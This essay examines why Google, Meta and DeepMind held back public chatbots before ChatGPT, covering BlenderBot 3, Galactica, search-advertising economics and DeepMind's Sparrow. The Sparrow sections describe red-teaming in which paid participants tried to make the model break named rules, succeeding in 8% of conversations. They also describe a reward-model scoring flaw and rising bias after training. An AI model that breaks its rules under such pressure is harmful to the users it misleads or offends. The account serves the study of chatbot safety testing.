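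Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried a more controlled release on 5 August 2022. It opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States. Users had to acknowledge that it might say untrue or offensive things and promise not to provoke it deliberately. Within days, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Popular Science recalled that the chatbot had also criticised Meta.

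Meta left BlenderBot 3 online and reported that by 8 August it had collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback, covering 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. Meta AI (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate, which would be about 290 of those messages. The true number could be higher, since users may have overlooked or enjoyed some offensive replies. Even so, a chatbot could draw no complaints in the great majority of its conversations and still be known for a few antisemitic ones.

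Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a forum in January 2023 that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject when a user asked about religion. Meta therefore got the bad headlines without a popular product.

Meta's other release that year, Galactica, lasted three days. It was a language model for science, trained on material that included 48 million papers. On launch day LeCun tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the tweet via MIT Technology Review. Scientists found that Galactica produced plausible falsehoods and some offensive text, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compared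 its fate to that of Tay, Microsoft's "infamous racist chatbot" from six years earlier.

People at Meta gave different reasons for the withdrawal. Joelle Pineau, who ran its AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that the company wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using Galactica. According to The Decoder, LeCun said that Galactica's team had made the decision alone, to protect their mental health, without interference from management or public-relations staff. The criticism did affect how Meta released its Llama model in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get access, and LeCun gave the "vitriol" over Galactica as the reason.

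ChatGPT came out two weeks after Meta took Galactica offline, and people loved it even though it also invented facts. This seems to support the view that the public forgives a start-up for what it would punish in a large company, and a Google employee who worked on AI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI seemed to have "fewer sins to pay for". But the two releases also differed in what users were told to expect. LeCun had promised scientific papers with references, so invented references broke that promise. OpenAI had warned users about false answers when it announced ChatGPT. Pineau blamed the gap between what people expected of Galactica and what a research project could do, and said that Meta should have published guidance on using it responsibly.

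Only Tay could have influenced Google's refusals in 2020 and 2021. Google had already announced AI Test Kitchen when BlenderBot 3 came out. Galactica could at most have confirmed a decision Google had made long before.

### How equal failure rates can lead to opposite decisions

In January 2023 LeCun tweeted that established companies that release flawed demonstrations "have less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups", as Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative* recounts. A simple calculation shows what has to be true for that to keep a chatbot off the market:

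expected result = gain from release − (chance of a scandal × loss if it happens)

Suppose a start-up and an incumbent have equally good chatbots, each with a 20% chance (an invented figure) of causing a scandal in its first year.

| Invented example | Start-up | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of existing business | $1 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Share of that value lost in a scandal | 10% | 1% |
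| Loss in a scandal | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss (20% of the line above) | $0.02 billion | $2 billion |
| Gain from release | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected result | +$0.48 billion | −$1 billion |

The start-up should release its chatbot and the incumbent should not, even though the incumbent would gain twice as much from a release and lose a much smaller share of its value in a scandal. The start-up would gain overall even if a scandal were certain, while the incumbent would need to cut the chance of a scandal to 10% to break even. The incumbent would therefore insist on a safer chatbot even if it cared no more about users than the start-up did.

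The result depends mainly on the assumption that a chatbot scandal would destroy 1% of the existing business. If the share were 0.4%, the incumbent's expected loss would fall to $0.8 billion and a release would be profitable. The break-even point is 0.5%. A release is a bad bet for a large company only if the damage would spread from the chatbot to the products that earn the money.

In *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022), Gizmodo asked whether people would still trust their search results if LaMDA began spewing hateful misinformation. Google couldn't test this directly without a release. Alphabet's shares fell after Bard made a factual error in February 2023, but by then investors were also worried about competition. A company can try to limit the damage to its reputation by labelling a chatbot as an experiment or admitting only a few users, as Google did with AI Test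 Kitchen.

The example also assumes that the incumbent loses nothing by waiting, which was reasonable until a rival launched. TheWrap argued in December 2022 that ChatGPT would make a release less risky for Google, because it would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have received and would make the public sceptical of chatbots. It would also make delay more dangerous. Suppose that a scandal now costs the incumbent 0.75% of its business instead of 1%, and that waiting costs it $0.7 billion in lost customers. A release has an expected result of −$0.5 billion, a smaller loss than waiting, so the incumbent should now launch even if its chatbot is no better than when withholding it was the right decision.

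### Whether reputation was a separate reason

Dean mentioned reputation, false answers, bias and toxicity in the same discussion, so it is unclear from the staff meeting which of them mattered most. In the same month, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, publicly emphasized the risks of the technology rather than the risk to the company, which staff heard about at the meeting. He told a conference that AI technologies came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", according to *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022).

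Google's public explanations before ChatGPT were about harm and accuracy. Because the reputational explanation comes from accounts given afterwards, it could be a later rationalisation. But a company has little reason to announce that it is protecting its brand, so Google's earlier silence is only weak evidence that reputation did not matter.

Mustafa Suleyman was at Google during this period and later ran Microsoft's AI business. In ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*, he says that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine search. His account suggests that the same people held several of these worries, though he was frustrated that LaMDA did not launch and may not describe its opponents generously.

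An executive could also honestly give either safety or reputation as the reason for holding back a chatbot, because both concerns are about the damage a bad reply could do. A chatbot's faults make a scandal more likely, and the scandal would do more harm to a company with a strong reputation.

The argument that Google had more to lose does not have to rest on self-interest. Billions of people used its search engine, while ChatGPT had only just come out. If people believed a Google chatbot because they trusted Google, its false answers could mislead far more people than ChatGPT's. When Pichai and Dean said that people had to be able to trust Google's answers, they could have been thinking of the users, the company or both.

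### Whether bad publicity tracks harm to users

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Google employees were frustrated with the company's AI safety process, partly because they felt that Google never turned its most advanced technology into products. They thought it feared bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias. The newspaper did not report how many employees felt this way or which products they meant. Worry about bias could also reflect concern for users, because a biased model can harm them as well as embarrass Google.

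At Meta, concern about the company's reputation was easier to tell apart from concern about harm to users. Before launching a product or publishing research, employees had to explain how people could misinterpret the work, and a misinterpretation can hurt a company without hurting any user. Public-relations staff also reviewed some projects.

Publicity is a poor measure of harm because failures that can be shown in a screenshot get more of it. An antisemitic remark is easy to capture and share. A wrong answer to a medical question may do more damage, but the person who believes it has no reason to post it. A screenshot also can't show a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

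In 2023 Shazeer told Wang that a company building an AI doctor had to be very careful about false information, but that AI friends were something "you can do really fast" because they were only entertainment. He also told No Priors that many lonely or troubled people were using Character because they needed someone to talk to. Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character's bots later sued the company, Shazeer and De Freitas. "This is the harm we were trying to prevent," a former Google employee familiar with its responsible-AI work told 60 Minutes.

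That recollection is anonymous and dates from after the lawsuits, which concern Character's product, not LaMDA. But it suggests that at least some of the caution inside Google was about harm to users rather than bad publicity. A company that feared only embarrassment might have considered a companion chatbot fairly safe, because the conversations are private and nobody expects them to be true.

Meta's behaviour counts against explaining Google's caution by reputation alone. Meta was also a very large company worried about publicity, yet it released two flawed systems to the public within four months. One possible reason is that Meta earned its money from social networks, so a false answer from its chatbot did not cast doubt on its main product. Google also became more tolerant of errors. Liz Reid, its later head of Search, told staff that "occasional problems" would not hold back AI features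 in search itself, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

Timnit Gebru, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, believed Google was slow to release its AI tools because it lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk damaging its reputation. If she is right, concern for its reputation kept Google from releasing LaMDA only while the company saw little to gain from doing so.

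## The view that chatbots threatened search and offered little in return

Google may have delayed releasing its chatbots for commercial reasons. It earned most of its money from advertisements shown with search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have left fewer people looking at them. A chatbot could also expose Google to legal claims, anger website owners and cost more to run than a search, and nobody had shown that it would earn enough to make up for all this. People inside Google or close to it described these worries to reporters in early 2023, which is good evidence that the worries existed, but there is no published evidence that any of them was the deciding reason for a refusal to release Meena or LaMDA.

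### Less room for advertisements

When someone searches, Google auctions places on the results page to advertisers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case United States v. Google explains that more queries mean more auctions, and that an advertiser who wins a place for a text ad pays only if the user clicks on it. A chatbot could reduce this income if people asked it questions they would otherwise have typed into the search box, or if Google put its replies on the results page, where they would push the ads aside.

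Employees told The Philadelphia Inquirer that colleagues had sent memos for years urging Google to build chat into search, which they considered an obvious next step. They also understood why Google might not want to hurry. The newspaper noted that a single answer takes away valuable advertising space.

Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, according to Fox Business. VOA's *Google Grits Over AI Costs* reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that Google handled 3.3 trillion queries that year. If search ads brought in only half of Alphabet's revenue, about $141 billion, the revenue at stake was roughly 4.3 cents per query.

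But advertisers pay to reach people who might buy something, so Google earns little or nothing from a question about the moons of Jupiter. The court found that even in 2025, people did not commonly use chatbots for commercial queries. A chatbot that mostly answered factual questions would therefore have cost Google much less than 4.3 cents for each query it took from search, and one that talked only about dogs would have cost it almost nothing.

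### Liability and angry publishers

Google could be more liable for a chatbot's harmful or plagiarised answers because they would be the company's own. The Philadelphia Inquirer listed this among employees' reasons for thinking caution was justified, and noted that Google had been slow and careful even with Instant Answers, an earlier addition to search. The article did not mention a legal opinion or a launch that lawyers had stopped.

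Website owners complained instead that LaMDA could condense material from many sites into one paragraph, and that readers satisfied with the paragraph would not visit any of the sites. Google was already in long-running disputes with news publishers. A person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that executives wanted to keep generative AI in search results from upsetting website owners, partly by including links to sources. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, said publicly in February 2023 that Google had been "very careful to take care of the ecosystem concerns", Fox Business reported. That month Google demonstrated AI answers in search without source links, and the omission caused some outrage, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*.

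Google had at least a partial solution by January 2022, when it reported that LaMDA had learned to add links to its factual replies. How much links help depends on whether people click on them. Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia later cited some evidence that people used the ordinary links less as a result. According to a Google document in the same case, a page linked from a summary got more clicks than it would have as an ordinary result. Publishers had reason to worry, but what happened in 2024 cannot show how much the problem mattered to Google's executives in 2020 or 2021.

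### The cost of each reply

A search engine looks up a query in an index built in advance, while a language model computes each reply afresh, which takes more processing on expensive chips. In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Sam Altman of OpenAI had put ChatGPT's computing costs at a couple of cents or more per conversation and called them "eye-watering", according to The Japan Times (2023).

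One projection by analysts, in a report that VOA carried, put Google's extra annual expenses at $6 billion by 2024 if a system like ChatGPT answered half of all queries in 50 words each. Spread over half of 3.3 trillion queries, that is 0.36 cents per query on top of the 0.2 cents that Morgan Stanley estimated for an ordinary search.

| Estimate | Cents per query |
|---|---|
| Advertising revenue, if search ads made up half of Alphabet's total | 4.3 |
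| Cost of an ordinary search | 0.2 |
| Cost of an AI reply, from the $6 billion projection | 0.56 |
| Cost of an AI reply, at Hennessy's ten times | 2.0 |

At Hennessy's ratio, answering half of all queries with AI would have cost an extra $30 billion, or half of Alphabet's 2022 profit of nearly $60 billion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated only $3 billion, partly because Google designs its own chips. The total depends heavily on how long the replies are and how quickly costs fall. Hennessy expected costs to fall quickly and called the expense "a couple year problem at worst".

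Even at 2 cents, a reply would have cost less than half of what an average query earned, so losing the ads was the bigger danger. Computing costs are also a poor explanation for refusing a small public trial, since a million conversations at 2 cents each would have cost Google $20,000. These estimates all date from after ChatGPT's release and mostly concern AI answers for search users in general. None of them shows what Google expected LaMDA to cost when the company turned down requests to release it.

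### Gebru's view that Google had too little to gain

Timnit Gebru's explanation, that Google lacked a business incentive strong enough to risk its reputation, could hold even if no one at Google feared for search. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ChatGPT might have changed Google's incentives, because the company perhaps now saw a way to make money from language models as a consumer product, and not only by using them to power search or ads. Google might also see a threat to its core business, she said, "so maybe they should take a risk." In this account, a rival's chatbot threatens search and gives Google a reason to release its own, which differs from the claim that Google held LaMDA back to protect search. Both could be true at different times, since waiting could protect Google's ads only until a rival offered a good chatbot.

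Microsoft's position shows how much the incentive to release a chatbot depended on market share. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that the new Bing would gain enough users and advertising revenue to outweigh the cost of running it. Google already had about 91% of the search market, according to an estimate from the data firm Similarweb that VOA reported, so it had far more users to lose than to gain.

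Gebru's view of Google's motives is an informed inference, and she worded the part about ChatGPT cautiously. She left in late 2020 and was not in a good position to know what the executives were thinking. She said of those who warned about harms, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Nick Frosst, who worked at Google Brain for three years before co-founding the AI company Cohere, gave the newspaper a similar account, saying that companies such as Google and Microsoft generally focus on using AI to improve their very large existing businesses.

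The available evidence on LaMDA's commercial prospects fits her view. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise how people searched the internet, but no business plan or revenue forecast for their chatbot has become public. Making money from a chatbot was still difficult years later. In spring 2025, Google sold subscriptions to its chatbot, by then called Gemini, but showed no ads in it, according to testimony cited by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Google wanted to send Gemini users with commercial questions to Search, where it could show them ads.

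### Language models inside search

In his April 2026 podcast interview, Pichai called the story that Google invented the Transformer and then left it unused "a bit misunderstood", PPC Land reported. He said Google's researchers had developed it to solve practical problems in translation and speech recognition, and the company then used it to improve search through BERT and later MUM, language models that help the search engine interpret queries. He credited the two models with some of the biggest improvements in search quality in that period.

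Apple's Eddy Cue, however, testified that search technology had improved only slightly in the previous five to ten years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). The filing argues the plaintiffs' case, but Cue was not an obvious ally of theirs, since Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on its devices.

Whoever is right about quality, Google did use its research. This does not show whether it held back chatbots to protect its advertising, because BERT and MUM help to choose better links and leave the results page and its ads in place, while a chatbot could replace the page. A company protecting its advertising would use systems like BERT and MUM and hold back a chatbot. A company worried about accuracy would do the same, since a model that only helps to rank other people's pages cannot make up an answer.

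Google's experiments with LaMDA are harder to explain if it simply wanted to keep chat away from search. The Google Assistant team tested LaMDA for a product that more than 500 million people used every month. Elizabeth Reid, then the vice president of search, told the Journal that Google had also been demonstrating search products with AI-generated responses internally since early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Google thought these responses would be most useful for queries with no one right answer, which it called NORA, and might also help with complex queries such as maths problems.

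Accuracy was still a problem. Users of tools built on LaMDA's technology told the Journal that these sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Fox Business reported that Reid compared language models to a child who feels obliged to answer and so makes up something plausible. She was speaking in early 2023, when Google wanted to show that it had not been caught unprepared, and an internal demonstration did not commit it to anything. But if her account is right, the people responsible for search were working on chat-like answers before a rival forced them to. According to Fortune (2023), Pichai said in April 2023 that people would "absolutely" be able to use language models within Google Search, though he would not say when.

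### Whether the threat to search decided a refusal

The Journal gives the most direct report of commercial fear among Google's leaders. Current and former employees and others familiar with the company said that executives had become wary of what public AI demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. The article in Fox Business traces this wariness to earlier controversies over bias, accuracy and the claim that LaMDA was sentient. The executives may therefore have feared that a scandal would make people trust Google Search less, rather than that people would prefer a chatbot to it. Mustafa Suleyman recalled that sceptics at Google thought LaMDA would undermine search, which is closer to the second fear, but he did not connect this to a particular decision.

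People have given other reasons for Google's actual refusals. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager, told the Journal that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Hennessy told a conference on 13 February 2023 that Google had been "hesitant to productize this because it didn't think it was really ready", according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023). He thought generative AI was one to two years from being truly useful to the broader public. As chairman, Hennessy was well placed to know what Alphabet's leaders thought, but he spoke a week after Google announced Bard and had an interest in making the delay look sensible. Executives who wanted to protect advertising revenue could also have given safety as their reason.

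The antitrust case against Google might have produced stronger evidence, because the lawyers could question its executives under oath and use its internal documents. The federal government and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over how it maintained its search monopoly. In its September 2025 opinion on remedies, the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that no witness at the first trial, in autumn 2023, had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. Google had good reason to mention such a threat, since evidence of new competitors would have helped its defence. But that trial was mainly about Google's payments to be the default search engine, so the lack of such testimony is only weak evidence about LaMDA.

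By the remedies hearing in spring 2025, generative AI was central to the case. Sissie Hsiao of Google testified that the company tracked "cannibalization", the loss of search queries to chatbots, and that Gemini was not diverting many. Google's AI summaries had increased the number of searches in the United States by 1.5% to 2%. Cue, however, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and the court accepted that chatbots might be part of the reason. Google was watching the threat by then, but the court's factual findings mainly cover developments since the first trial and do not explain decisions Google made between 2020 and 2022.

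The plaintiffs also quoted a Google document about the company's "innovator's dilemma", the difficulty a successful company has in adopting a technology that could disrupt its main product. According to the US Department of Justice, the document warned that Google's measures of success rewarded only incremental improvements and that search might not stay competitive for long without dramatic changes. This suggests that search could have held back a chatbot even if no executive was worried about ads, because staff judged by small gains in search would have had little reason to champion one. But the filing does not give the document's date, and the quoted passages do not mention LaMDA.

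Gabriel Weinberg, chief executive of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that Google took two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch to introduce AI Mode, its conversational form of search. The plaintiffs used this to argue that Google had not innovated because it lacked competition. Weinberg's company stood to benefit from restrictions on Google, and his example concerns the years after ChatGPT's launch.

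No public document, sworn testimony or named witness shows that Google refused to release Meena or LaMDA in order to protect search. The lack of a written record is not strong evidence that this never happened, because a company facing a lawsuit over its search monopoly had good reason not to write down that it was withholding a product to protect that monopoly. A stronger objection to the commercial explanation is that Google turned down even the smallest request, when De Freitas and Shazeer asked at one point for only outside researchers to have access to the chatbot. That would have taken almost no queries from search and cost very little to run.

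## Why DeepMind did not release Sparrow

DeepMind ran no search engine and sold no advertisements, so the threat to search advertising is a less obvious reason for its caution. When its researchers presented Sparrow in September 2022, they said they had built it to study how to make a chatbot follow rules and that it was too flawed to deploy. Their test results support that judgement. Some later articles said that DeepMind had postponed a release, but nothing it published that September mentioned one.

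### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow is built on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest LaMDA. Glaese and colleagues first turned Chinchilla into a chatbot without further training. They wrote a prompt, text that the model reads before each conversation, which showed a user talking with a well-behaved assistant. Chinchilla then replied as the assistant. They used this prompted version as the baseline for judging Sparrow.

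The researchers then wrote 23 rules. Some forbid harmful language, such as threats and stereotypes. Others stop the chatbot from offering financial advice or claiming to have feelings. In Thompson's list in *DeepMind Sparrow Dialogue model*, the last few cover good conversation, such as staying on topic and not repeating itself. The baseline seldom produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so the researchers identified most of the possible harms from earlier studies instead of from its mistakes.

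Paid participants did two main jobs:

- **Choosing between replies.** A participant read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. When DeepMind was teaching Sparrow to search, two of the four options came with a passage from the web and two did not, so the choice also showed whether searching had helped.
- **Breaking a named rule.** A participant saw one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had.

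Attacks were more useful when participants were told which rule to make Sparrow break. Participants asked to elicit any harmful reply rarely thought of financial advice, although their instructions listed it. Raters also agreed more on whether a reply was harmful when they judged it against specific rules rather than one general rule against harm. Their agreement was 0.53 with the specific rules and 0.37 with the general one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

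DeepMind used the two sets of judgements to train two reward models, both fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla. One predicts which reply people will prefer, and the other estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule.

DeepMind first trained Sparrow to imitate replies that participants had preferred, along with good replies from conversations in which it had followed the rules. It then used reinforcement learning, with both reward models scoring Sparrow's replies. The practice conversations started from questions in a public collection, chats between Sparrow and people, or hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Sparrow also practised by playing both the user and the assistant. A penalty for straying too far from the original model kept it from settling on a single high-scoring reply.

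The second reward model mattered because people do not always prefer the safer reply. When the researchers trained a version on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more than the baseline's, but it broke rules more often. Adding the rule scores and the hostile conversations to the training reduced violations, and people still preferred the model's replies to the baseline's.

### One question, from search to reply

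On 9 September 2022 a user was asking Sparrow about the International Space Station and followed up with "What do they do up there?" Sparrow had to work out that "they" meant the astronauts. In its full form, it answers a question like this in five steps:

1. It writes four replies without looking anything up.
2. It writes two search queries, for example about the work of astronauts on the station.
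3. A program sends the queries to Google and takes two results for each, keeping a passage of up to about 500 characters from each page.
4. Sparrow writes one reply from each of the four passages, which makes eight candidates in all.
5. The reward models score the candidates, and the user sees the winner, together with its passage if it has one.

In that conversation, Sparrow answered the user and quoted a source. When the user then asked whether Sparrow would go to space itself, it said, without citing a source, that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere, as its rule against posing as a human required.

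The formula for choosing the winner multiplies two numbers:

score = P × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the predicted chance that a person would prefer this reply to an average one. Each R is the predicted chance that the chatbot followed one of the n rules, and the part in brackets is the average of these chances. The table compares two invented replies, assuming the formula covers all 23 rules.

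| Invented example | Cautious reply | Popular reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people prefer it to an average reply | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Chance of keeping each of 22 rules | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of keeping the remaining rule | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Average over the rules | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Sparrow would send the popular reply despite its 80% chance of breaking a rule, because one probable violation barely changes an average over 23 rules. The reinforcement learning score also averaged over the rules, so training may have weakened the signal from a single serious breach in the same way. It is unknown how many of Sparrow's real failures happened like this.

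Generating eight candidate replies to every message is also expensive, as Glaese and colleagues acknowledged. The expense would have mattered in a free public service, though it matters little in a study with paid participants.

### How often Sparrow's evidence supported its answers

DeepMind's best-known result for Sparrow comes from 220 replies in which it answered a factual question and showed a passage from the web. Raters judged 78% of these replies to be both plausible and supported by the passage. The baseline scored 61% when it had to search before every reply, and 71% when reward models helped choose each reply from eight candidates, so more of the improvement came from choosing among replies than from making Sparrow write better ones.

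DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), described the 78% as applying whenever someone asked a factual question. In the paper, the figure covers only replies that came with evidence, and Sparrow showed evidence in 84% of the cases where raters thought it was needed. Multiplying the two gives about 66%, which slightly understates Sparrow's performance because some of the replies without evidence were correct refusals to answer medical questions.

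As with LaMDA's groundedness score, a false answer could count as supported if its source was wrong. To measure accuracy more directly, some of the researchers fact-checked 100 conversations in which people had asked Sparrow factual questions without trying to trick it. The researchers rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true, and added that anyone looking for wrong answers would easily find them.

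Even so, participants called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy after about 70% of these conversations, compared with 54% for the baseline without search. Showing a source lets careful readers catch mistakes, but it may also reassure readers who don't check it.

### How often Sparrow broke its rules under attack

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of their conversations. DeepMind reported that the baseline broke rules roughly three times as often, which would be about one conversation in four. These rates are per conversation, whereas LaMDA's safety score was per reply, so comparing them does not show which chatbot was safer.

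As with LaMDA's safety score, the rate in ordinary use would probably have been lower, because these participants were all trying to cause a failure. Suppose that 1% of the public's conversations were attacks of this kind and that Sparrow broke a rule in 0.1% of the rest (both figures are invented). The overall rate would be

0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.18%

or fewer than one conversation in 500. DeepMind did not measure the rate in ordinary use, and a public release would have been the surest way to find out.

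The 8% could also understate what a determined attacker would achieve. A conversation counted as a failure only if Sparrow broke the rule the participant was targeting. Members of the public can also try as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, people also learn from their failures and share the tricks that work.

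The average also hides large differences between rules. Training made it harder to get Sparrow to break most of them, but not the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested several causes. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a medical answer or a stereotype, because its searches did not exclude forums. The researchers had also collected less data on some of the more distressing rules to protect participants' well-being. And many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded violations.

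A public chatbot with these weaknesses would have given medical advice to people who sincerely asked for it. Describing a symptom invites the kind of reply that the rule against medical advice forbids, even when the user is not attacking the system. Ordinary use might therefore have resembled the test more closely for this rule than for the rules against threats or hate speech.

### Bias and missing rules

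Sparrow's rules, like LaMDA's safety score, could not catch bias that shows only across many conversations. To look for it, the researchers used three existing sets of test questions that a model can answer in line with a stereotype or against it. They scored the results from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always in line with it). On one set, about gender and occupations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10, which means the share of stereotyped answers rose from 53% to 55%.

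Another set, called BBQ, includes questions that the text does not give enough information to answer. For example, a story might say that an old man and a young man met at a bus stop, then ask which one is forgetful. The right answer is "I don't know". On questions like this, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It increased in 10 of the 11 categories, with some of the larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. The trained model seems to have become less likely to answer "I don't know", and when it guessed, it tended to choose the stereotype.

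These increases are small, and the baseline was already biased. But they came from the training that was supposed to make Sparrow safer, and more of the same training might not have removed them. Pichai's explanation for LaMDA was that it had not had enough RLHF, whereas Sparrow's developers found faults that RLHF did not fix and sometimes made worse.

The rules were also incomplete. Glaese and colleagues had chosen them to test the method, and wrote that they would "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". When participants attacked the baseline without a specific rule in mind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, involving misinformation or dangerous information. The reward model worked well with 23 rules, but the researchers expected to need a redesign for hundreds or thousands.

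It was also unclear who should write the extra rules. Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's three supervisors, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that DeepMind's researchers couldn't write them alone and would need outside experts and the judgement of ordinary people. The rules would eventually have to work across languages and cultures, he said, but DeepMind had studied Sparrow only in English.

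### Whether DeepMind had a product to withhold

DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model, and Irving told VentureBeat that the company had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He said "We're not close to there" about businesses using it in a digital assistant or in more specialised products. Irving knew the system well and, like Ghahramani at Google, spoke before ChatGPT came out.

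The paper also gives a reason for building Sparrow that did not require turning it into a product. The researchers expected that AI systems would one day do work too complicated for people to judge unaided, and that people might judge it better by discussing it with a chatbot. They worked on dialogue partly to gain experience for this.

They illustrated the idea with one of their own discussions. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and then tried to flirt with it, and Sparrow answered that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the conversation was good. A third then noticed that Sparrow didn't need to mention its own gender. If several experts needed a discussion to judge one harmless exchange, a single paid rater could easily misjudge a harder one.

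However, research aims don't fully explain why the public could not try Sparrow. Meta's BlenderBot 3 was also a research project, and Meta had opened it to American adults the month before. DeepMind could have offered a similar demonstration with warnings and received far more conversations to learn from than it could pay for. Sparrow's flaws better explain why DeepMind didn't, since Irving cited them when he explained the decision.

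Press reports from the following months conflict. In October 2022, IoT World Today's *DeepMind Unveils New AI Chatbot* (2022) said that DeepMind had "launched" Sparrow, but DeepMind had only announced it, and the public could not use it. Three months later, EMARKETER's *Google's DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year* (2023) said that DeepMind had "postponed Sparrow's release over public safety concerns" in September. Neither the September announcement nor Irving's interview mentions an earlier release plan that DeepMind could have postponed. EMARKETER may have interpreted Irving's reasons for not deploying Sparrow as a decision to delay it.

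### What became of the private beta

TIME published the first public mention of a possible release on 12 January 2023, in a profile of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. Hassabis said DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for selected users, some time that year. TIME explained that DeepMind was taking its time to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said.

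That explanation is puzzling, because Sparrow had been quoting its sources since September. DeepMind may have wanted to make the feature more reliable. Sparrow could use only one short passage at a time, often copied its wording, and could not tell whether a website was trustworthy. Like Irving, Hassabis was describing a system that needed more work, not a finished chatbot that DeepMind was holding back.

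It is also unclear whether ChatGPT prompted the plan. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalled interviewing Hassabis for the profile in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. If Hassabis mentioned the beta then, DeepMind was already considering a limited release before ChatGPT became a success. But the profile compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so Perrigo must have added at least that part later and may have asked Hassabis more questions.

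Some other publications made the plan sound firmer. The Independent (2023) stayed close to the original, saying that DeepMind was considering a release, but Analytics India Magazine wrote that DeepMind had "announced its plan" to release a rival to ChatGPT. In March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Sparrow would be released more widely that year, and that DeepMind was still developing the chatbot's ability to cite references.

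There is no public record that the beta ever opened. Seven weeks after the Axios article, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Alba and Love (2023) presented the merger in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* as an attempt to avoid falling behind. Google had already announced Bard, so the merged laboratory had little reason to test a second chatbot under another name. This is the most likely explanation for Sparrow's disappearance, but DeepMind does not appear to have given its own.

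The release of ChatGPT also made the competition with OpenAI feel like a war to Hassabis, according to Rosa Del Mar's (2026) summary of an interview with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. A small, careful trial of a research system would not have helped much in such a contest.

### Hassabis's doubts about language models

DeepMind was also slow to build a public chatbot because Hassabis had underestimated language models, according to Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). For almost three years after ChatGPT's release, Mallaby often met Hassabis to talk about AI. In an extract published by UX Magazine, Hassabis admits the mistake and gives two reasons for it.

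One issue was the grounding problem, the question of how words become connected to the things they describe. Hassabis used to think that a machine that had read all of Wikipedia would know a great deal but would probably not understand that a dropped glass smashes, or how an object's weight feels. He believed it would have to learn such things by acting in the world or in a simulation. DeepMind's original business plan had listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among the field's influential mistakes. Hassabis now thinks that language carries more of this knowledge than he had assumed, and that people pass on some of their own experience when they give a model feedback.

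He had also thought human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to capture. But the internet held roughly fourteen trillion words, enough for a model to learn about most of what people do. He told Mallaby he would have expected the result to be much worse.

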